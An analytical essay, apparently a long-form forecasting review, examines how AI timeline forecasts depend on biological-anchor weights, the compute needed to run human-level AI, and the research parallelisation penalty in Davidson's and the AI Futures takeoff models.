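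The medium-horizon anchor is much of the reason the median moves so little when the weights change. If a forecaster split all the weight equally between short horizons and evolution, the median would be 10³⁶ FLOP, in a range between the two anchors that has little probability. Moving ten percentage points of weight from evolution to short horizons would lower that median by more than 2 orders of magnitude, roughly four times as much as moving ten points from long to medium horizons does in Cotra's mixture.

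Some disagreements about the top of the range also matter more. Cotra thought that a 25% chance of needing more than evolution's total was defensible. If the extra 15 points come proportionally from the six anchors, the reconstructed median rises by 1.4 OOMs, or about four years in Bio Anchors. She could also see how someone might put the chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be enough near one third, instead of 80%. If all the displaced weight went to evolution, the median would rise by almost 5 OOMs and arrival would come some fifteen years later. Doubts that today's training methods can produce such a system at any affordable scale therefore affect the arrival date much more than the balance between horizons of hours and minutes does.

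The weights have also changed since 2020. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs of late 2026 would be equivalent to a little under 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Repeating Cotra's cut at that level, on the grounds that AI has not yet had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, removes 13% of the reconstructed probability and raises the median requirement by 0.9 OOMs. This cut probably removes too much, because companies need time to put a new system to use, so its economic effects may appear years after training.

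### Moving the whole distribution

Changing an assumption that all the anchors share shifts the median compute requirement by the full amount of the change, because every anchor's requirement moves together, whereas reweighting leaves each one the same. Davidson changed such an assumption in a Monte Carlo run that lowered the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude and brought his median arrival date forward by almost ten years.

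To lower the reconstruction's median by 5 OOMs through weights alone, a forecaster would have to give no weight to the genome, evolution, or the medium and long horizons, and put 43% on the lifetime anchor and 47% on short horizons. None of the forecasters whose reweightings appear below changed the weights nearly that much.

The early part of Davidson's distribution barely moved. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, the date by which 10% of runs had reached full automation went from 2029.6 to 2027.0. Those runs had low requirements and were already only a few years from meeting them. But the date for 90% of runs went from 2100 or later to 2055.

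The lower requirement also shortened takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put his personal probability of takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25% with a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and 40% with 10³¹. The effective FLOP gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to full automation, so a lower requirement for full automation leaves less room for a long takeoff.

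### Published reweightings

The most explicit alternative weights come from the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gave three sets. His best guess adapts Cotra's model, his aggressive version favours cheaper training, and his independent impression allows for wars, pandemics and other factors outside the model:

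| | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 | about 2041 |

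Hobbhahn lowered the weight on the evolution anchor because modern training methods are far more efficient than natural selection and can use existing human knowledge. He gave the genome anchor almost no weight because he saw no plausible way to convert bytes of DNA into parameters.

These changes account for little of the 16 years between his best guess and Cotra's. In the reconstruction, his best-guess weights lower the median requirement by 0.7 OOMs, which moves the date by about two years. The rest comes from his other changes. Cotra used 2 to 3.5 years for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, and he used 1.3 to 1.6. He also assumed that transformative AI would need about a third of the brain's computation to run, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much. His aggressive weights put 56% on the two anchors with the lowest compute requirements, which lowers the median by 2.3 OOMs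 but explains only five to seven of the 20 years.

Cotra also revised her own forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that training on short horizons looked more promising to her, which amounts to shifting weight towards the anchors that require less compute. But she had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and seen faster progress than she expected, so we can't tell from the update how much the weights alone changed her forecast.

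In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates. The reconstruction supports this for the median, which falls by only 0.1 OOMs, or a few months, when the medium-horizon anchor gets the whole 90%.

Reweighting the anchors does change the rest of the distribution. The amount of compute that has a 10% chance of being enough rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude, which would delay the earliest plausible dates by about four years. The amount that has a 75% chance falls by 1.7 orders of magnitude, which would bring the later dates forward by roughly seven years. The weights therefore matter more to someone who wants to know the chance of AI arriving very soon than to someone who only wants the median.

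Alexander attributes the failure of Cotra's forecast mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress. He reports that when John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with measured growth rates, it gave an arrival date of 2030. The date shifted by well over a decade with no change to the biological requirement.

### Shared assumptions

The anchors share assumptions, so a median that hardly depends on their weights does not show agreement between independent lines of evidence. Five of the six anchors use an estimate of the brain's computing power, and four use the same rule for how much data a network needs. All six assume that enough computation, with ordinary improvements in algorithms, will produce transformative AI. An error in any of these assumptions shifts several anchors in the same direction, and no choice of weights can correct it.

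Cotra assumed that data needs grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that they grow in direct proportion, as she noted in the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. For a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ data points. At 30 data points per parameter, a ratio that one commenter quoted for Chinchilla, the network would need 9 × 10¹⁵, or 1.1 OOMs more. All three neural network anchors rise by that amount. This raises the reconstructed median by 0.9 OOMs and delays arrival by two or three years, a larger shift than most reasonable reweightings produce.

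Another commenter used the same finding to argue for a lower requirement. Evolution could not easily give people longer lives to gather experience, the commenter argued, so it may have made their brains larger than they would otherwise need to be. An AI with plenty of data might then need a much smaller network to match a person. Others replied that people learn from carefully chosen material, so a result about networks trained on internet text may not apply to people.

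The economist David Roodman objected to the averaging itself. In a review of a draft, excerpted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he argued that all the anchors are supposed to measure one quantity. Bayesian statistics combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their distributions, which favours values that no measurement makes very unlikely, whereas a weighted sum does not require the anchors to agree. Roodman preferred a single framework with two levels of training, one corresponding to learning within a lifetime and the other to evolution or to researchers' search for better designs.

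Commenters answered that the anchors are rival hypotheses. The first transformative AI can't need both a short and a long horizon, so it makes sense to give each of those distributions a probability but not to multiply them. This seems to describe correctly what Cotra did, since her weights are the chances that each anchor best describes the smallest training run that would work. Roodman's method would narrow the distribution more than it would move the median. Multiplying the reconstruction's six bell curves gives a median of 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, only 0.7 OOMs below that of the weighted sum, but shrinks the standard deviation to 1.2 OOMs. That would be a remarkably precise estimate from six anchors that differ so much.

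Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach. By Alexander's account, he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He compared this to the aeroplane, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. If he is right, reweighting the anchors would not help, because the true requirement might lie far from all of them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly avoids, including some about how developers would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had raised but defended the method as a way to find rough limits on the date.

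Events have partly supported each side. Alexander points out that no new paradigm had overturned the calculation by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones, and the first now looks likely. A weakness of Karnofsky's defence is that if the anchors only supply limits, the tails of the distribution matter more than its median, and the tails depend most on the weights.

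Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the model was little more than an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If the available computation keeps growing, it eventually reaches any anchor, even the one based on evolution. Alexander replied that cheaper computing is one background assumption among many. The objection is stronger against Bio Anchors than against newer models, which depend much less on cheaper hardware.

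### What newer models use instead

GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, took its training requirement from Cotra's method, as Davidson's model did. It gives an arrival date of 2034 with its median inputs. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon instead. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that benchmark results now provide better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain.

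Cotra's effective horizon length is how long a system must act before its training gives useful feedback, whereas the time horizon measures how long a system's tasks would take people. Alexander treats the two as nearly the same when he says that AI has already passed the point where the short-horizon anchor could be right, because systems can do tasks that take people hours. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. But a system could learn day-long tasks mostly from short lessons, and Cotra wrote that the effective horizon would be short if short-horizon skills transferred well to longer ones. Progress on long tasks may therefore be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

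The newer approach still requires forecasters to judge how long a time horizon AI needs before it seriously speeds up its own development. Alexander says the AI Futures team put this between a few weeks and a few months. If two forecasters disagree by a factor of four, their dates differ by two doublings, or about eight months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

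## How much compute it takes to run a human-level AI

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it once, because the system has to run a huge number of times while it learns. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the 10¹⁰ FLOP it needs to classify a picture.

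Moravec and Kurzweil used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to run a human-level AI. In Davidson's central case, that amount could be a thousand times larger without delaying the arrival date much.

### Estimates of the brain's computation

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does. He gave most weight to counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. That method suggested 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

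He put less trust in estimates scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, because the rest of the brain may work differently. He also looked for an upper bound on the compute based on the brain's energy use, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to run a human-level AI, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. These figures assume the right software, which might be very hard to create. They also assume enough memory and fast enough connections between chips, which in practice are often tighter limits than processing speed. The most efficient software might use much less computation than the brain, since it doesn't have to work the same way.

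The range of compute requirements, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, looks wide enough to matter. By Davidson's figures in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a chip that delivered 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rented for about a dollar an hour. At that price, a human-level AI would cost 10 cents an hour to run at 10¹³ FLOP per second, about $10 at 10¹⁵ (a brain's worth of computation), and $1,000 at 10¹⁷, which is more than almost any employer pays a person.

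### Why the running cost rarely delays automation

In Davidson's model, AI automates a task once developers have done a large enough training run and the world has enough computing to replace everyone who does the task. The date is therefore the later of two dates:

automation date = max(date of sufficient training, date of sufficient running capacity)

If there is enough compute to run a human-level AI before there is enough to train one, changing the amount needed to run it doesn't affect the arrival date unless the change makes running possible later than training. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, running capacity is rarely the bottleneck, and accounting for it changes the length of takeoff by less than a year.

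Davidson started from an estimate that running a human-level AI would take 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. He then divided this by 3 because AIs would not need sleep or leisure, by 2 because they would be better motivated than human workers and, for research, by another 10 because they could think much faster. This lowers the effective compute requirement to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for research and 2 × 10¹⁶ for other work. The summary uses a round 10¹⁶.

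At that rate, the 10³⁶ FLOP that Davidson thought necessary for training would run one human-level AI for 10²⁰ seconds, or about 3 trillion years. The same amount of compute would run 3 trillion AIs at once for a year. Including chips not used in the training run, Davidson estimated that the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AIs by the time developers trained the first. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people were working on the software of leading AI systems.

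The table shows how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) the compute needed to run each AI could rise before there were too few AIs for three kinds of work. The thresholds are 30,000 people for leading AI software and Davidson's 16 million for chip research, which he thought was 10 to 100 times too high. The threshold for all cognitive work is 10 billion AIs, the number at which he judged that their combined abilities would clearly exceed humanity's. The lower rows scale his figure of 10 trillion AIs in proportion to the training requirement. A negative number means there would be too few AIs even without a rise.

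| Training requirement (FLOP) | AIs the world could run | AI software research | Chip research | All cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 8.5 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 10³³ | 10 billion | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| 10³¹ | 100 million | 3.5 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

In the central case, the compute needed to run a human-level AI could rise by 3 OOMs, to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, before it delayed the automation of all cognitive work. That is a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's main range. The requirement could rise much further before it delayed the automation of AI software research, even though Davidson's model allots that research at most about 20% of the world's compute, which lowers the figures in the software research column by 0.7 OOMs.

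If each human-level AI took 10²¹ FLOP per second to run, the world could run only 100 million of them when the first one was trained. That would still be thousands of times the number of researchers working on leading software, but 100 times too few to replace everyone. The delay would probably be short. In Davidson's Monte Carlo, the median doubling time for software is 0.2 years by the last year before full automation. At that pace, better software alone would make up the shortfall in about 16 months.

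In the Monte Carlo results, the need for enough compute to run the AI adds little delay after training. The median date for training an AI that can do every cognitive task is 2043.2, and the median date for having enough compute to automate those tasks is 2043.3. At the tenth percentile, where training requirements are low, the dates are 2029.1 and 2029.6.

The compute needed to run an AI has a second, weaker effect before full automation. If each AI needs less compute, developers can run more of them on each automated task and so speed up research, but the tasks that people still do limit the gain. In a simplified example of Davidson's, AI has automated half of all tasks. Output doubles if the AIs only match people's output per task, and rises eightfold if the number of AIs is unlimited. By the same formula, output would rise 7.5-fold if AIs did 1,000 times as much per task as people, and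 6.6-fold if they did 100 times as much. A tenfold increase in the compute needed to run each AI would therefore reduce output by only 12%.

### Low training requirements

The slack depends on training taking far more compute than running. If training takes only 10²⁸ FLOP, the same computation could run 32,000 AIs for a year, about the number of people already working on leading software. Discussing progress after human-level AI, Davidson wrote that if training takes less than roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too few AIs to speed up research much.

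Chip research employs more people, so it runs short sooner. Davidson put its threshold at about 10³¹ FLOP but marked the figure as still to be confirmed. The median requirement in his alternative Monte Carlo was the same, so the shortage isn't limited to extreme cases.

If AI turns out to be easy to train, developers will probably reach human-level AI while a single training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. That would leave more chips for running the AI and reduce the shortfall in the table. An AI that takes less compute to train may also be smaller and take less compute to run. With a training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, if each AI takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run instead of 10¹⁶, the world could run 10 billion AIs instead of 100 million, and the shortfall would disappear.

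### Trading training for thinking time

Spare compute for running an AI is useful if the AI does better when it has longer to think. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which a model wrote 100 solutions to a maths problem and chose the best. This improved its performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Developers could therefore use less training compute than the full requirement and make up the difference by giving the AI longer to think.

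In Davidson's example, developers do a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10³⁶ FLOP required. The world then has enough compute to run 100 billion of the AIs that a full training run would produce. The undertrained AI uses a hundred times as much compute for each unit of work, so the total output equals that of 1 billion fully trained AIs. Davidson guessed that using more runtime compute in this way could lower the training requirement by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and including this tradeoff shortened his best-guess timeline by about five years.

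The trade also uses up the slack. Suppose that training falls x OOMs short and that thinking time makes up the difference one for one. The world's computing is then smaller by x OOMs, because developers reach the lower target earlier, and each AI's work costs x OOMs more. The spare capacity for all cognitive work, which was 3 OOMs, becomes

3 − 2x

and runs out at x = 1.5. If running costs were ten times higher to begin with, it would run out at x = 1. Developers would then need half an OOM more training, which would take about 11 months at the average growth rate in Davidson's best-guess run.

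Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude, so under these assumptions moving from one end to the other would shift the arrival date by more than three years. That is probably an overestimate, because extra thinking is unlikely to replace training without limit. If AIs stop benefiting from more thinking while there is still spare compute, the compute needed to run them again has almost no effect on the date.

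### The brain estimate in the training requirement

The brain estimate has a much larger effect when it also changes the training requirement. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work for her biological anchors. A tenfold increase in the brain estimate raises her neural network anchors by at least 1 OOM. If a network that does ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters, it needs more training data, and the anchors rise by 1.8 OOMs.

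Raising the brain estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would delay arrival by roughly 8 to 12 years if the whole training requirement rose by the same factor, since each order of magnitude in that requirement adds two to three years. The effect on the combined distribution would be somewhat smaller because the evolution anchor does not depend on the human brain, unless the need for extra data offset the difference.

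Changing the estimate of how much compute the brain uses has a large effect on the predicted arrival date if the modeller changes it everywhere it appears in the model, but hardly any if they change only the compute needed to run the AI.

### Computing for running AI in 2026

Davidson's central case had so much computing to spare for running AI partly because he expected developers to need 10³⁶ FLOP of training. The largest runs so far are equivalent to a little under 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If human-level AI needs only 10 to 100 times that much, the world will have far less computing to run it on than he assumed.

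Developers have also made the trade he described. Since 2024 they have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Both can use much more computation per request than a chatbot that replies immediately.

Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, now appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. It concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun, but cautioned that the two figures are hard to compare.

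In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run agents, which are among the most demanding uses, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. This fits Carlsmith's warning that FLOP per second is an incomplete measure of what a computer can do.

A shortage of computing for customers does not have to slow AI research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 22 million H100 chips since 2023, so OpenAI's share was around 2 to 3 million. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Even with 2020 algorithms, OpenAI could have run 200,000 to 300,000 AIs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each if its chips ran at their peak, or perhaps a third as many at realistic speeds. Even the lower number is far more than the number of researchers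 at any AI company. The leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, so they could also buy capacity from others.

Serving customers and training models compete for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. If a lab had to give half of its training compute to customers, its largest run would shrink by 0.3 OOMs. With effective compute growing by about 1.2 OOMs a year, this would delay the lab by about three months. The lab might avoid even that delay, since customers' payments help it buy more chips.

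A developer could also protect its largest training run by cutting its other uses of compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small share of the research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. But much of the rest goes to experiments, so cutting it could slow the search for better algorithms.

Replacing people throughout the economy would take much more computing than the world has now. The roughly 48 million H100-equivalents in use by autumn 2026 could run about 5 million AIs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. If running efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, as Gundlach and colleagues' price data suggest, they could run about 3.5 billion. If developers trained a human-level AI today, the world would be 0.5 to 3.3 OOMs short of the 10 billion in the table. At the latest growth rate for agents, closing that gap would take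 between eight months and five years, or less if the first AIs sped up the work.

So there still seems to be enough spare compute to automate AI research, but probably not enough to automate all cognitive work soon after the first human-level AI. A tenfold error in the estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level AI would now shift the date for automating all cognitive work by about a year and a half, at the same growth rate.

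## How much is lost when more researchers work in parallel

The trillions of AIs in Davidson's central case would speed up research only to the extent that they could usefully work in parallel. His model accounts for this with a parallelisation penalty, which depends on λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. In Kannegieter's test on the model's website, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045, although in theory λ has no effect on the forecast for hardware or software.

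Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The model raises research input to the power λ:

effective research = (research input)^λ

A lower λ means a stronger penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. At 0.7 they get 1.62 times as much done, and at 0.1 only 1.07 times.

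### Why the penalty cancels on paper

Davidson gives the derivation in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*. If research input grows at a constant rate, then

output growth = λ × r × input growth

Output here is FLOP per dollar or algorithmic efficiency, and r is the return to research from the hardware model, now measured against effective research. Davidson still fits it to past growth rates, but the penalty enters the fit:

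r = past output growth / (λ × past input growth)

Putting this r back into the first equation gives the forecast:

future output growth = past output growth × (future input growth / past input growth)

The penalty cancels out of the predicted long-run growth rate. If output has doubled five times for each doubling of research input, r is 5 with no penalty. With λ at 0.7, effective research has grown more slowly, so each doubling of it must have produced more doublings of output, and r is about 7.1. If input growth then rises from 5% to 17% a year and stays there, both versions predict that output growth will eventually rise from 25% to 85% a year.

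The same result holds in a more general model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives an equation for how the growth rate itself changes. If β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, it becomes

rate of change of log(output growth) = λ × input growth − β × output growth

When growth is steady, the left side is zero, and output growth divided by input growth equals λ/β. A long period of steady growth can therefore be used to estimate this ratio, but not λ or β separately. (Many economists call this ratio r, whereas Davidson's r is 1/β, so the two can differ a lot when λ is low.) According to the paper, steady growth is a reasonable description of past algorithmic progress but is unlikely to last if AI starts to improve itself.

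### Why faster growth brings it back

Davidson notes one significant exception to his derivation. When research input starts growing faster, a lower λ lengthens the delay before progress also speeds up.

A lower λ lengthens the lag already seen in hardware because it makes the accumulated research larger relative to each year's addition. If input has always grown at 5% a year, the accumulated total equals 20 years of research at the current rate when λ is 1, and 200 years' worth when λ is 0.1. A lower λ also means that extra researchers add less each year, so a larger workforce takes much longer to make a noticeable difference to the total.

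For a jump in input growth from 5% to 17%, the equations can be solved exactly, and the delay turns out to be proportional to 1/λ. The table keeps the ratio of five doublings per doubling of input and ignores physical limits:

| λ | Fitted r | Years until half the speed-up appears | Output gained in 10 years (OOMs) | Output gained in 20 years (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
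| 0.7 | 7.1 | 12 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 22 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 87 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Without the jump, output would grow by 1.1 OOMs in 10 years and 2.2 in 20. So at λ = 0.1, almost none of the benefit of faster input growth arrives within two decades, even though the long-run forecast is the same in every row.

Over ten years, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 reduces progress by 0.4 OOMs. At the average growth rate in Davidson's best-guess run, this would delay arrival by about ten months. Over twenty years, the reduction is 1.8 OOMs, which would delay arrival by a little over three years. These figures cover only one kind of research, but in the full model the same lag slows both hardware and software.

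λ matters even more when the amount of research jumps suddenly, rather than its growth rate. If AI multiplied research input by 100 overnight, progress would immediately become 100 times as fast at λ = 1, 25 times as fast at 0.7, 6 times at 0.4 and 1.6 times at 0.1. Refitting r doesn't narrow these differences, because it only makes every version start from the same pace.

This helps explain why Davidson ranks the penalty third among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. The cancellation fails most during takeoff, because research input grows fastest when AI is taking over the work. The arrival date moves less because takeoff is only a small part of the run.

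### Kannegieter's runs

Kannegieter first presented his result as a general delay of five years. In the discussion *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a commenter found that the same change added two years under the "aggressive" preset and three under their own preferred values. Kannegieter agreed that the five years applied only to the best-guess settings. The aggressive result is probably the better guide now, since the updated median in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is closer to that preset's 2027 than to the best-guess settings' 2040.

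A fall from 0.7 to 0.1 also covers nearly the whole range of opinion about λ. In the table above, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.4 reduces output about half as much as lowering it to 0.1. If the full model behaves similarly, choosing 0.4 instead of 0.7 would shift the arrival date by about two and a half years at the best-guess settings and one year at the aggressive ones.

The website probably adjusts r when a user changes λ. If r stayed fixed, changing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 would cut the long-run pace of hardware and software progress to a seventh and delay full automation by far more than five years. If the website does adjust r, the five-year delay comes mostly from the lag and the smaller boost that research gets from AI labour.

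A strong penalty also has an effect in the opposite direction, which these runs may understate. If a thousand researchers working side by side get in each other's way, one researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast is much more useful than they are. Davidson calculates that running AIs 1,000 times faster, instead of running 1,000 times as many, multiplies their productivity by

1,000^(1 − λ)

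This gain is tenfold at his best guess for λ, about two thirds, and he included it in the model. It would be 63-fold at λ = 0.4 and about 500-fold at 0.1, so anyone who lowers λ should also raise the gain. Davidson likewise told Kannegieter that a strong penalty would make the boost to research larger just as human-level AI arrived. The boost could shorten the last part of the run considerably, but it would come too late to make up for slower progress in the years before.

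### Estimates of λ

Kannegieter chose 0.1 based on research cited on Davidson's website. Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study of machine learning estimated λ at between 0.02 and 0.13, and a meta-analysis of research in general by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves found about 0.2. Kannegieter also argued that AI research would be unusually wasteful, because rival companies and countries would duplicate each other's work and inexperienced investors would back hopeless projects. When a commenter objected that most fields have these problems, Kannegieter agreed that duplication was not unique to AI but maintained that hype would attract more bad investments than usual.

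Davidson thought the penalty for adding researchers in parallel might well be stronger than he had assumed, but he gave two reasons why past data could exaggerate it. First, salaries rise when spending on a field rises quickly, so doubling the budget does not double the number of researchers. He had tried to choose growth rates for the number of people rather than for spending, so applying a penalty estimated from budgets would count the rise in salaries twice. Second, the average quality of researchers tends to fall as a field expands, but copies of an AI are all equally good.

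Another commenter questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI assistance at all. If AI automates half of the research cycle, the same people may work twice as fast, with no researchers added in parallel. Research would then go twice as fast whatever the value of λ. Modeling the assistance as a doubled workforce would give a speedup of only 7% at λ = 0.1.

In a later discussion, one forecaster gave a median of 0.4 for λ and said there was very little evidence to narrow it down. Another pointed out that this would make 1,000 average researchers equivalent to one working 16 times as fast, which seemed implausible, but also to 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which seemed reasonable. The second forecaster settled on about 0.55 for changes of the size that AI companies are likely to see. On this view, the right value of λ depends on how large the research effort already is.

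The AI Futures Model uses a λ of about 0.5, so coding speed grows roughly with the square root of the number of programmers. If AI help is worth having four times as many programmers, coding goes twice as fast. In early 2026, the model's creators gave a median estimate that AI help at the leading companies was worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which makes coding about 1.3 times as fast.

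In this model, the penalty applies to coding labour but not to research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that further gains in coding matter less and less once a shortage of computing for experiments holds the project back, and that better taste drives the fastest takeoffs. The penalty is not among the inputs with the largest effects on the date of full coding automation. One of the model's creators agreed that the penalty should ideally be different for AIs than for people, because AIs may coordinate better.

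### Limits on how many researchers can help

A constant λ implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.5, for example, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times faster. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers it hires, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them in sequence.

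Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes a ceiling instead. The amount of useful research depends either on the available researchers and equipment or on the technology for dividing up and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. This technology includes simulators that let engineers test many designs at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He thinks the technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, the historical data provide little evidence about the ceiling.

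After automation, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the ceiling rises. The outcome then depends on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. If the ceiling keeps pace with the number of researchers, the usual models are correct. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises more slowly than technology in general, automation may increase the growth rate only once.

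Many more AIs than people may be able to work usefully in parallel. New copies need no training, and they can share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large team of them may explore fewer ideas than a human team of the same size. Some experiments also require long sequences of calculations that extra chips can't shorten.

The ceiling matters mainly once AI does most of the research, so it is more likely to lengthen takeoff than to delay the first years of automation. It could delay full automation more if large teams of agents reach the ceiling while people still do much of the work.

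### Inputs fitted to past data

Errors cancel in any group of inputs that a modeller fits to the same historical trend. Past growth determines the inputs' combined effect, so a forecast that relies on the same combination will be about right even if each input is badly wrong. The errors stop cancelling when the future differs from the past in a way that affects one input more than another.

A sensitivity analysis has to preserve this link. If λ is set to 0.1 and r is left at 5, the earlier example implies that output grew by 2.5% a year in the past, when it actually grew by 25%. A Monte Carlo analysis that draws λ and r independently will include many runs that contradict past growth in this way, so it will overstate the uncertainty in the arrival date.

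*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar problem with estimates of the returns to software research. The estimates come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed the extra computing. The error would matter little in a forecast where researchers and computing keep growing together. It could be serious if AI multiplies the research workforce while the supply of chips barely changes, as people usually assume when they discuss an intelligence explosion.

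Unlike more years of steady growth, a sudden change in research input would separate λ from r, because λ determines how quickly progress responds. Trammell suggests creating such a change by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far the ceiling can rise. He writes that researchers have barely studied the question.

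## Reducing a model from 33 inputs to eight

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, rebuilt it with eight and still got a date in the early 2030s, with a median of late 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. Most of the 25 inputs he removed therefore seem to have little influence on the date. One exception among them is whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, which can move full coding automation in the larger model from 2028 to 2049.

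### Two equations

Kwa's first equation describes software progress:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is algorithmic efficiency and S′ is its rate of change. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so there are twice as many people per remaining task when f is 0.5 as when it is 0, and a hundred times as many when it is 0.99. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and to computing power.

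The last exponent, β, again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(−β). If β is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, the same research effort produces a tenth of the original growth rate.

The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks. The speed of automation is v. The equation can also be written as

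(1 − f) / f = (E / (C × S))^v

In this form, multiplying effective compute by ten divides the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks by 10^v, which is about 2.2 in the middle of Kwa's range.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share automated in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share of research returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
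| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
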